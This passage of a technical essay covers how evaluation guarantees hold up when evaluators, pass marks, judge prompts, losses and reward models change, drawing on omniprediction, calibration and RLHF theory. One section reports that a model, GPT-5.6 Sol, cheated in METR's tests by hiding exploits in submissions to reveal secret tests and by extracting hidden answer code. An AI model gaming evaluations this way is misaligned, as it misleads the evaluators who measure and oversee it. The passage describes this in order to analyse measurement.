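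Zaichyk keeps the loss fixed throughout. To adapt the upper bound to a drifting evaluator, one needs two assumptions:

- Each update changes any model's risk by at most a constant times the distance that the evaluator moves. The Lipschitz condition above supplies this.
- The evaluator for step $t$ is settled before anyone draws case $t$. It may depend on all the earlier cases, but if it responds to the case that it is about to score, the expected loss is no longer the risk and the noise need not average out.

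The same proof then works with the evaluator's movement added to the drift term. The lower bound doesn't automatically carry over, because its construction moves the data rather than the evaluator.

Even with these assumptions, a low drift rate doesn't mean that the risk is still close to the value originally certified. In the earlier example, the evaluator moved 0.1 in total over twenty updates, or 0.005 per update. With $L=2$, the average one-step change in risk is at most 1 point, so recent scores are still a fair guide to the next ones, apart from sampling noise. But after all twenty updates, the risk may be as much as 20 points from the certified value. A dashboard that compares each month only with the month before could show small changes throughout.

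Zaichyk's theorem can be applied unchanged by treating the evaluator's verdict as part of the data, but only if the joint distribution of cases and verdicts changes smoothly. Moving a pass mark from 0.70 to 0.71 violates the smoothness assumptions, because an answer scoring 0.705 was certain to pass before the change and is certain to fail after it.

### Pass marks

Suppose an output gets a score $s(z)$ between 0 and 1, and its loss is 1 if the score is below a pass mark $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Raising the mark even slightly changes the loss from 0 to 1 for any output whose score lies between the old and new marks. A Lipschitz constant for the loss as a function of $\tau$ would therefore have to be at least 1 divided by the change in the mark, which grows without limit as the change shrinks.

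The average loss can still change smoothly. Raising the mark from $\tau$ to $\tau'$ affects only the outputs that score between them, so

$$R_{P,\tau'}(h)-R_{P,\tau}(h)=\Pr\big(\tau\le s(z)<\tau'\big)\;\le\;m\,(\tau'-\tau),$$

where $m$ is the highest density of scores between the two marks. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the density is 1, and raising the mark by 0.01 fails another 1% of outputs. If the scores bunch up near the mark and the density there reaches 3, the same change can fail 3%.

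The bound fails if many outputs have exactly the same score, because the scores then have no finite density at that point. Suppose 12% of outputs score exactly 0.70, which is also the pass mark. Raising the mark to 0.701 fails all of them, so a change of 0.001 raises the risk by at least 12 percentage points.

Rating scales with a few whole numbers routinely produce clusters of identical scores. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of how AI judges respond to rewording, uses 250 summaries that experts had rated for coherence from 1 to 5. The experts' average rating rounds to 4 for 34.8% of them. If a pass mark of "4 or above" were applied to these rounded scores, changing it to "above 4" would fail another 34.8% of the summaries, whereas moving the mark from 3.1 to 3.9 would have no effect.

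Unlike $L$, the density $m$ depends on the model and the data distribution. A tester who measured $m$ for last year's model therefore cannot assume that this year's model has the same value. This is especially true if the developer trained the new model to score above the mark, because many of its scores may then lie just above it.

A tester who kept the scores does not need the density. For one fixed model and scoring method, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error in the whole observed distribution of scores. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the true share of outputs below a mark exceeds the observed share by at most 1.2 percentage points, for all marks simultaneously. The tester can therefore choose the mark after seeing the scores and keep the same margin that Hoeffding's bound gave for a single mark fixed in advance.

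The same idea covers some changes in how one summarises the losses. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021) defines a class of summaries whose values for two loss distributions differ by at most $L$ times the largest gap between the cumulative distributions. One estimate of the loss distribution therefore gives bounds for every summary in the class. For losses between 0 and 1, the mean has $L=1$ and the average of the worst tenth of losses has $L=10$. A regulator who switched from the mean to the worst-tenth average after the test would still have a valid bound, but its margin would be about 12 points instead of 1.2.

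### A rule with no small version

Some evaluator changes don't come in small sizes. The choice of how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, which METR had to make, is one of them. In one case Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR gave wide intervals for two of the three time horizons:

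| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The first interval contains neither of the other two estimates. It describes the statistical uncertainty under one rule, and more runs would narrow it without bringing the estimates under different rules closer together. Discarding runs also breaks the assumption of an independent sample, because it selects cases by what the model did on them. Here it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

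One could make the choice gradual by giving each cheating run a loss $c$ between 0 and 1. The risk would then be Lipschitz in $c$, changing by the share of cheating runs times the change in $c$. The time horizon can change much more, because it is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%. If success declines slowly as tasks get longer, a modest change in the success rate moves the crossing point a long way. As an invented example, suppose success falls by 5 points each time the task length doubles. A rule that adds 23 points to the success rate at every length then moves the crossing by 4.6 doublings, a factor of 24, which is about the ratio between METR's highest and lowest figures. A bound on the change in risk may therefore be a poor guide to the change in a headline number calculated from that risk.

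METR considers none of the three figures robust and says 270 hours is well outside the range that its tasks can measure reliably. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard rule. Comparing them under another rule would require rescoring the other models' cheating runs as well.

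METR also believes that the prompts in its test software and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. If so, new wording changes what the model does as well as how its work is scored, and stored outputs would not show the change in behaviour.

### Can anyone estimate $L$ for an AI judge?

When a language model acts as the judge, its prompt is part of the evaluator. If $d$ measures the difference in meaning between two prompts, the bound can be too loose to limit the change in risk. Software can estimate this difference by turning each prompt into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* did this for its reworded prompts and found an average similarity of 0.93 out of 1, a distance of 0.07. If a single yes/no verdict flips between prompts that far apart, the loss changes by 1, so $L$ must be at least $1/0.07\approx14$. The bound for an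 average rewording then allows the risk to go from 0 to 100%.

An average version of the condition, like the density bound for pass marks, might still work if more similar prompts produced more similar verdicts. In the same experiment, however, the correlation between prompt similarity and verdict agreement was −0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. All the prompts were close paraphrases, with similarities of 0.92 to 0.95, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range. The distance may well distinguish a paraphrase from an entirely different rubric, but it did not help predict which paraphrases would produce similar verdicts.

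The judges' scores agreed much less across paraphrases of a prompt than across repeats of the same prompt. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement fell from 0.89 to 0.24, or to 0.40 using the average in the paper's main table. People given the same rewordings had an agreement of 0.80. The choice of prompt had less effect on the judges' correlation with human scores, which differed by at most 0.02 between the default prompt and the best one. Many verdicts can flip with little effect on the average if they flip in both directions, so a rewording may have a large evaluator gap and still change the average risk very little.

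Bellibatlu and colleagues separated the effect of a prompt's wording from the judge's inconsistency. They gave 25 judges each item under two wordings, then repeated the same prompts unchanged. To calculate the net effect of wording, they took each judge's self-agreement, meaning its agreement between two runs of the same prompt, and subtracted its agreement across wordings. They averaged the result over the judges whose self-agreement was at least 90%.

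| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Factual accuracy | yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Preferred response | A or B | 4.5 points |
| More relevant passage | A or B | 3.4 points |

Models from the same company tend to share weaknesses. After allowing for this, only the first two losses were reliably above 2 points, the smallest effect the researchers considered meaningful. Rewording also affected some judges much more than others. Without correction for noise, it changed 2.0% of Gemma 4 31B's factual verdicts and 19.6% of Magistral Small's.

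The coherence figure overstates the effect on averaged ratings, because most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. One step on a five-point scale changes a loss that runs from 0 to 1 by 0.25. If every disagreement were a single step, 18.1 points of lost agreement would correspond to an evaluator gap of about 4.5 points. With a pass mark at 4, the lost agreement was only 7.4 points, but each disagreement changes the loss by 1. The pass mark therefore makes the judge look more consistent but could make the measured risk more sensitive to wording.

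The correction for noise can make a noisy judge seem robust. For yes/no verdicts, the net loss of agreement equals the average squared difference between the judge's probabilities of answering "no" under the two wordings, while the gap between expected losses is the average absolute difference. If a rewording moved every probability by 0.2, the gap would be 20 percentage points but the net loss of agreement only 4. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness, software that let it judge items in batches, the measured sensitivity fell by 40% to 86% because the judge agreed less with itself. An estimate made through one interface may therefore not hold in another.

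Their sample contains no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the instructions in each of the forty pairs required the same judgement. They also discuss a dissenting view from Hua and colleagues, who argue that much reported prompt sensitivity comes from rigid answer matching and that AI judges reduce it. That argument covers variation in the models under test but not how much variation the judge adds, which is what matters for $L$.

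Smaller studies support this. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent prompts led to different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases, although ten questions and two judges are too few to estimate the rate precisely. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges' scores change when the rubric order, score labels or reference answer changes, and that the size of the effect varies between models. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats typos, line breaks and synonyms as small changes, but a reordered or reframed rubric as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. This seems the safer policy, because similarity of meaning predicted agreement poorly.

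Experiments like these cannot establish a worst-case $L$. The largest ratio of score change to prompt change in a sample is only a lower bound on $L$, since an untried prompt may give a larger ratio. A tester can measure the gap for each wording on a list fixed beforehand, but this gives no guarantee for any other wording.

A small $L$ can also be misleading. A judge that ignores its rubric would easily satisfy the Lipschitz condition, because its scores would hardly move when the rubric changed. The bound would be valid for the judge's verdicts but would give no information about the risk that the new rubric was meant to measure. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge follows its rubric by reversing the meaning of rubrics for medical conversations while keeping the answers the same. A judge following the rubric should have reversed every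 verdict, but the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reversed only 16.8% of its verdicts on one model's answers and 32.2% on another's. Some of these failures may come from faulty rubrics, since another language model wrote the reversed versions, although the researchers checked them by hand.

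## Can a model be trained before its final loss is known?

The bounds so far keep the model's outputs fixed while the evaluator changes. Users of a model that reports probabilities can also change how they act on those probabilities. For example, a hospital that starts to treat missed cancers as more serious can refer patients at a lower reported probability without retraining the model. For some families of losses, a developer who specifies the family before training can produce one model that performs nearly as well on each loss in the family as the best rival model for that loss.

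### Thresholds for changing costs

Suppose a model reports a probability $p$ that a patient has a disease, and the hospital must decide whether to flag the patient for treatment. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. Flagging has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, and not flagging has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

$$p\;>\;\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

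*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. The threshold is 0.5 when a miss and a false alarm cost the same, and it falls to 0.2 when a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) works through the opposite case, where a false alarm costs four times as much and the threshold rises to 0.8.

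The rule needs calibrated probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability $p$, a share $p$ turn out positive. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients and a calibrated model:

| Reported probability | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 90 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 70 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the hospital flags only the last group, which produces 30 false alarms and 150 misses. If each error has a loss of one unit, the total loss is 180. If the loss for a miss then rises to four units, the same decisions have a total loss of 30 + 600 = 630. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 flags the middle group too, which produces 240 false alarms and 60 misses. This reduces the total loss to 240 + 240 = 480 without retraining the model.

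The new threshold makes the best use of the model's outputs, but it does not keep the risk low. The total loss is still much higher than the original 180 because the new loss function penalises errors more heavily.

The saving also depends on having kept the probabilities. If the hospital had stored only the yes/no decisions made at the old threshold, it could keep those decisions (630), flag everyone (780) or flag nobody (880). The 900 unflagged patients have an average risk of 17%, which is below the new threshold, and the hospital could not tell which 300 of them are worth flagging.

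Calibration errors can stay hidden until the costs change. If the model had reported 0.15 for the middle group, whose true rate is 0.3, the decisions at the old threshold would have been the same, so testing them under the old loss could not have revealed the error. At the new threshold, the hospital would wrongly leave the group unflagged, and the cost would stay at 630.

### Multicalibration and omniprediction

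Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A model that predicted 0.22 for all 1,000 patients would be calibrated, since 220 of them have the disease, but at a threshold of 0.2 it would flag everyone. As *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) notes, calibration controls averages, not individual probabilities. Suppose the middle group consists of 150 older patients with a 50% risk and 150 younger ones with a 10% risk. A prediction of 0.3 for the whole group is still calibrated, but a rule that flagged only the older half of the group would reduce the total loss from 480 to 405.

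Multicalibration closes this kind of gap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as a fairness condition, which requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups as well as overall. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, restate it using covariance. Their model sorts cases into cells $S_1,\dots,S_m$ and reports the average outcome $p_i$ of each cell. Let $\mathcal C$ be a class of rival rules. The cells are $\alpha$-approximately multicalibrated if every rule $g$ in $\mathcal C$ satisfies

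$$\sum_i \Pr(S_i)\,\big|\mathrm{Cov}\big(g(x),y \mid x\in S_i\big)\big|\;\le\;\alpha.$$

In other words, once we know a patient's cell, no rule in the class adds much information about the outcome. The rule that flags the older half of the middle cell fails this test for small $\alpha$. Its covariance with the disease is 0.10 in the middle cell and zero in the others, so the sum is 0.03. Splitting the middle cell by age would bring the sum to zero. Training algorithms work roughly this way. They look for a rule that still helps predict the outcome within the cells, use it to split them, and stop when they find no such rule.

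The main theorem turns this condition into a guarantee about losses. It covers a loss $\ell(y,t)$, for an outcome $y$ of 0 or 1 and an action $t$, under three conditions:

- For each outcome, the loss is convex in the action.
- There is an interval of actions on which the loss changes by at most $B$ times the change in the action.
- For each outcome, that interval contains an action whose loss is within $\eta$ of the lowest possible.

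These losses need not lie between 0 and 1. The family includes squared error, logistic loss and errors with any fixed costs for false alarms and misses. If the cells are $\alpha$-approximately multicalibrated for $\mathcal C$, the model $f$ that reports the cell averages satisfies, for every loss in the family,

$$R_{P,\ell}(k_\ell\circ f)\;\le\;\min_{g\in\mathcal C}R_{P,\ell}(g)+2\alpha B+\eta.$$

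The function $k_\ell$ turns a reported probability $p$ into the action $t$ in the interval that minimises $p\,\ell(1,t)+(1-p)\,\ell(0,t)$. For the hospital, $k_\ell$ is the threshold rule. Calculating $k_\ell$ requires only the loss and no data. Gopalan and colleagues call a model with a guarantee of this form an omnipredictor.

When a miss adds four units of loss, $B=4$ and $\eta=0$. With $\alpha=0.03$, the rival's loss can be lower by up to 0.24 units per patient under the theorem, or 240 units per 1,000 patients. The actual gap was 75 units per 1,000. Steeper losses require much finer multicalibration. For the exponential loss, reducing $\eta$ to 0.01 requires $B=100$, and $\alpha$ must then be 0.00005 to keep the total gap at 0.02.

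The proof compares the model with one rival $g$, cell by cell:

1. Within a cell, replace $g$'s actions on the positive cases by their average, and do the same for the negative cases. Because the loss is convex, this can only reduce $g$'s expected loss.
2. Since $g$ has little covariance with the outcome in the cell, the two averages are close together. Replacing both by $g$'s overall average in the cell raises the expected loss by at most $B$ times the movement. Over all cells this adds at most $\alpha B$ for each of the two outcomes, which is where $2\alpha B$ comes from.
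3. The rival now takes a single action throughout the cell. The best single action for a cell with average outcome $p_i$ is $k_\ell(p_i)$, up to $\eta$, and the omnipredictor already takes it.

The loss enters only through $B$, $\eta$ and $k_\ell$, so nobody has to know it when forming the cells.

A simpler model may not work for every loss in this way. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with two inputs between 0.1 and 1, where the probability of a positive outcome is $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$. The best line for separating positives from negatives has a different slope for each ratio of costs. Moving a linear rule's threshold shifts its line without changing the slope, so it cannot turn the best line for one ratio into the best line for another. Recalibrating the rule's scores does not help either.

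*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) gives a second proof that does not require convexity. It compares the real world with an imaginary one in which each outcome is drawn at random from the model's reported probability. The reports are true in the imaginary world, so acting on them with $k_\ell$ is optimal there. If the model is calibrated, its decisions have the same expected loss in both worlds. If it is also multiaccurate, meaning that its errors average to zero under a suitable set of reweightings of the cases, the same holds for the rivals' decisions. The model's decisions therefore have an expected loss no higher than the rivals' in the real world too. The reweightings depend on the losses, so the developer has to know the family of losses in advance.

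### Forecasting for unknown decision-makers

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) considers a forecaster who issues a probability $p_t$ each day without knowing who will use it. Each user takes the action that would be best if $p_t$ were the true probability. The user's loss is then a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. Forecasting well for every possible user therefore means doing well under every bounded proper scoring rule.

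They measure this by regret, the total loss from following the forecasts minus the total loss from assuming the event's overall frequency $\beta$ every day. The U-calibration error is the largest regret under any proper scoring rule with values between −1 and 1:

$$\mathrm{UCal}=\sup_{\ell}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ell(p_t,y_t)-\ell(\beta,y_t)\big].$$

Forecasts can do better under one scoring rule and still leave some users worse off. Suppose it rains on 500 of 1,000 days, and a forecaster who always gives a probability of 0 or 1 is right 80% of the time in both wet and dry weather. The average squared error is 0.20, which beats the 0.25 from saying 0.5 every day. A user bets each day on rain or no rain, winning 0.9 for a right bet and losing 0.9 for a wrong one on wet days, but only 0.1 either way on dry days. If the user assumed a 50% chance of rain, they would bet on rain every day and win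 400 in total. If they followed the forecasts, they would win only 300, because the forecasts are more certain than they should be. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper scoring rule has this weakness.

Calibrated forecasts limit every user's regret. The calibration error is the sum of the differences between the expected and actual number of events for each value the forecaster reports. If the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on 35 of them, that value contributes 5. If utilities are between −1 and 1, no user's regret exceeds four times the calibration error.

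But calibration is stricter than users need. Suppose it rains on half of $T$ days and the forecaster always says 50%. Moving each forecast towards the true outcome by a different amount, no larger than 0.001, makes every value occur only once. The calibration error then jumps from zero to almost $T/2$, although no user is worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues give a randomised method whose expected U-calibration error grows only as $\sqrt T$, the usual rate for a single known loss. Worst-case calibration error must grow faster than this, at a rate of at least $T^{0.528}$.

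A tester only needs to check V-shaped scoring rules, each of which corresponds to a decision with one threshold, because the error under the worst of them is at least half the U-calibration error. The problem is harder with more than two outcomes, and forecasts can be calibrated for each outcome separately and still serve some users badly. *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* (Luo and Senapati, 2024) shows that the best achievable error for $K$ outcomes over $T$ rounds grows as $\sqrt{KT}$, or only as $\log T$ if the proper losses are Lipschitz.

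U-calibration is stronger than omniprediction in that it does not assume the days are independent or come from a fixed distribution. But its benchmark is much weaker, because the forecaster only has to do as well as one that makes the same prediction every day.

### How much data the guarantee takes

Early methods needed far more data to give a guarantee for infinitely many losses than for one. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) brought the requirement close to that of a single loss, for all losses of bounded variation. The rises and falls of such a loss, added up as the prediction goes from 0 to 1, stay below a fixed limit. Bounded proper losses and 1-Lipschitz losses are included. The resulting models were randomised, so two identical patients could receive different predictions. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) removed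 the randomness while keeping the same rate at which error falls as data grows.

The next table shows how the number of cases grows as the permitted excess risk $\varepsilon$ shrinks. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the comparison class, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful.

| Goal | Growth | At $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimality for one loss | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 10,000 |
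| Omniprediction, Noarov and Roth | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 10,000 |
| Multicalibration | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | 1 million |
| Omniprediction, an early deterministic method | $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ | $10^{20}$ |

Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, explain why going through calibration takes more data than necessary. Checking calibration at one reported value takes many cases with that value, so the model can use only a few distinct values, but matching the rivals may require reports that vary finely from case to case. No method can be calibrated and match the rivals with a worst-case error below the order of $n^{-2/5}$, whereas omniprediction can reach $n^{-1/2}$. Their method avoids this conflict by relying on threshold losses like the hospital's. Every proper loss for a yes/no outcome is a mixture of these, so a guarantee for every ratio of costs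 covers all bounded proper losses. Methods that went through calibration did worse in their experiments on simulated data and sales forecasts.

The competing rules must come from a limited class, however. Gibbs and Tibshirani show that without this limit, the model has to estimate the true probability for every case. Even if that probability changes smoothly, the error may fall only as $n^{-1/(k+2)}$ with $k$ inputs. For ten inputs and a million cases this is about 0.32, again ignoring constants. A realistic amount of data can guarantee that the model does nearly as well as the best rule in $\mathcal C$, but usually not that it is nearly optimal for every loss.

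Several results extend the family in other directions:

- Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025), in *Panprediction*, cover a declared collection of patient groups as well as losses. The permitted error grows for small groups, and is ten times as large for a group that makes up 1% of the population.
- *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (2022) lets users add constraints when they choose their actions, as well as a loss.
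- *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) handles numerical outcomes. One of its bounds grows as $1/\varepsilon^{17/3}$, which is about 200 billion at $\varepsilon=0.01$.
- *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) treats forecasts made one at a time. It notes that proper losses can jump at any threshold, so checking a fixed grid of thresholds generally does not cover them all.

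The model can also be simpler than the early methods suggested. In *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores*, Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026) study matching losses, a family that includes logistic loss. They prove that, for a known data distribution, there is a single weighted sum of the inputs and a single non-decreasing curve that together do as well as the best linear score for every loss in the family. For two or three classes, they also give a learning method that needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases under extra conditions on the inputs and losses, but they do not claim that it runs quickly in general.

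### When the data change as well

Multicalibration can also protect against some changes in the data. Under covariate shift, only the mix of inputs changes, here from $P$ to $Q$. Let $w(x)$ be how much more common an input is under $Q$ than under $P$. Then, for every reported value $v$,

$$\mathbb E_Q\big[(y-f(x))\,\mathbf 1\{f(x)=v\}\big]=\mathbb E_P\big[w(x)\,(y-f(x))\,\mathbf 1\{f(x)=v\}\big].$$

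If the model is multicalibrated for a class of functions that includes $w$, the right-hand side is zero, and the model is calibrated under $Q$ too.

For the lender whose share of high-income applicants rose from 30% to 45%, $w$ is 1.5 for high incomes and about 0.79 for low ones. A model calibrated within each income group therefore stays calibrated after the shift, and would under any other mix of the two groups. For the comparison with rival rules to hold as well, the developer has to add the product of $w$ and each rival rule to the class. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a general transfer theorem of this kind. It also cites earlier work in which multicalibrated models matched, and often beat, the standard method of reweighting the old data to resemble the new.

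This argument fails under concept shift, where the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the argument to this case with weights that depend on both inputs and outcomes. The developer then has to anticipate how the relation might change, which is much harder than listing groups of applicants.

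If the proportions of positives and negatives change but the cases within each class look the same as before, the model needs only a new threshold. *Classifier Calibration* gives the example of a model trained on balanced classes, which should use a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.5 if positives become four times as common relative to negatives. Making the loss for a miss four times as large has the same effect.

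### Where the guarantee stops

The outcome being predicted must stay the same. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention death in hospital within 12 hours, readmission within 30 days, and a heart attack or similar event within 10 years. A calibrated probability of one of these outcomes is not a calibrated probability of another, and no choice of $k_\ell$ can convert one into the other.

The lender's change from a 90-day to a 30-day rule has the same problem. Suppose the three groups in the table above are borrowers, with probabilities of default under the old rule. Under the new rule, their true default rates are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.75. If a missed default costs four times as much as a false alarm, the lender should now flag everyone, at a cost of 670. The model still predicts 0.1 for the largest group, so the threshold of 0.2 leaves those 600 borrowers unflagged, which raises the cost to 820. The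 old labels did not record how many borrowers paid between 30 and 90 days late.

The lender could have avoided this by predicting a probability distribution over the number of days late, since both rules depend on that number. A single predicted number would not be enough. Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which an outcome is 0 with probability 0.4 and is otherwise uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1. The mean, 0.54, minimises expected squared error, and the median, about 0.83, minimises expected absolute error, but neither can be calculated from the other. Predicting a distribution also requires an outcome that somebody eventually observes, which a reward model trained on human preferences may not have.

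The loss must also lie in the declared family. Gopalan and colleagues illustrate why with three fair coin flips, where $y=1$ if the number of heads is even. No weighted sum of the flips has any covariance with $y$, so a model that always reports 0.5 is perfectly multicalibrated for weighted sums. Any prediction based only on that report has a 50% error rate. Yet the rule "predict 1 if there are at least two heads" is wrong only 25% of the time. This rule applies a cut-off to a weighted sum, which puts it outside the comparison class. Moving the cut-off into the loss makes the loss non-convex. The developer could have covered this case by including cut-offs in the class before training.

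Many losses also depend on more than a prediction and an outcome. When maintainers reject a working patch for poor style, a calibrated probability that the patch passes its tests doesn't help predict their decision.

Metrics that are not averages over single cases fall outside the theorem as well. The F1 score is a common example:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. For the 1,000 patients, flagging only the group at 0.7 gives an F1 of 0.44, and flagging the group at 0.3 as well raises it to 0.52. Now suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients at 0.7 instead of 100, and the other groups stay the same. Flagging only the 0.7 group gives 0.76, and adding the group at 0.3 lowers it to 0.73. The right decision for a patient at 0.3 therefore depends on who the other patients are, and no fixed function of the reported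 probability can give it.

Probabilities are still useful for F1, but the threshold has to be chosen using data from the population, so a new population may need a new threshold. According to Gopalan and colleagues, earlier work showed that fitting a probability model and then choosing a threshold gives the best F-score among classifiers built by thresholding models of that type. That comparison is much narrower than the one Gopalan and colleagues make.

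Finally, someone has to change the decision rule when the loss changes. If the hospital's software keeps the old threshold of 0.5 after the loss from each miss quadruples, it incurs 150 avoidable units of loss for every 1,000 patients. Monitoring the model would not reveal this, because its probabilities are as well calibrated as before. The omniprediction guarantee applies to $k_\ell\circ f$, the model together with the rule for the current loss, so an organisation that certifies only $f$ has not certified the decision rule.

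## What happens when the training reward is itself a learned estimate?

A developer who cannot write down a loss can try to learn one from people's choices. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, does this in two stages. First, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which response they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call the language model a policy because it gives each possible response a probability.

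The developer cares about a target reward, such as people's considered judgement, which the reward model only approximates. The evaluator therefore differs between training and deployment even if nobody revises it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is 1 minus the reward, and the additive bound applies. But the evaluator gap in that bound is an average over the policy's own responses, and training shifts those responses towards ones that the reward model overrates.

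### Three sources of error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between the score that a developer measures and the score that the policy would get under the target reward. Both scores include a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the model as it was before RLHF. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the log ratio

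$$\ell_\theta(x,y)=\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. A response that is 20 times as likely under the new policy has a log ratio of about 3. The average log ratio over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, measured in nats. A few rare responses can have extreme log ratios, so developers often clip each one to lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$.

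With $n$ prompts and $m$ responses to each, the measured score $\hat J$ and the target score $J^\star$ satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat J-J^\star|\le(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2nm}}\right)+C(\theta)\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}+\beta\,\mathbb E|\ell_\theta-\ell_\theta^\tau|.$$

The first term bounds the sampling error and comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to the prompts and again to the responses. With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, $\beta=0.05$, $\tau=5$ and 95% confidence, the term is 0.033, or 3.3 points on a 100-point reward scale. Unlimited responses per prompt would reduce it only to 2.2 points, because the prompts are also a sample.

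The last term is the error from clipping, where $\ell_\theta^\tau$ is the clipped log ratio. If 2% of responses have a log ratio of 10 and the rest are below the threshold of 5, the term is $0.05\times0.02\times5=0.005$. More data does not shrink it, because clipping changes the objective. A lower threshold reduces sampling error but increases clipping error. Tang and colleagues show that the total is smallest when the threshold clips a particular share of responses, about 4.4% for this sample size.

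The middle term, the reward-shift error, is usually the one to worry about.

### The coverage coefficient

The exact KL penalty is the same under the learned and target rewards, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is the reward model's average error on the policy's responses. Let $e(x,y)$ be the learned reward minus the target reward. Let $D_{\mathrm{train}}$ be the distribution of prompts and responses used to train the reward model, and $D_\theta$ the distribution that the policy produces. If $w=D_\theta/D_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the ratio of their probabilities, then

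$$\big|\mathbb E_{D_\theta}[e]\big|=\big|\mathbb E_{D_{\mathrm{train}}}[w\,e]\big|\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_{D_{\mathrm{train}}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{D_{\mathrm{train}}}[e^2]}.$$

The equality reweights the training distribution to match the policy's, and the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second square root is $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}$, the reward model's root mean squared error on its training distribution. The first is the coverage coefficient,

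$$C(\theta)=\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\theta\,\|\,D_{\mathrm{train}})},$$

where the $\chi^2$ divergence is the average of $(w-1)^2$ under $D_{\mathrm{train}}$. The coefficient is 1 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

If the learned reward has a root mean squared error of 0.1 and the coverage coefficient is 3, the learned reward can be off by up to 0.3 on average. At a coefficient of 10 the limit is 1.0, the largest error possible for a reward between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative. A policy reaches a coefficient of 10 if it produces only responses that together made up 1% of the training distribution, in the same relative proportions.

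Ordinary optimisation gets there quickly. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the reference policy writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks its favourite. Suppose the reference policy also wrote the reward model's training responses, the prompts have the same distribution, and no single response is common. Then $C^2$ is about $n^2/(2n-1)$:

| Responses sampled, $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Coverage coefficient | Error allowed if $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}=0.1$ |
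|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 18 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 4.3 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 22 | no limit |

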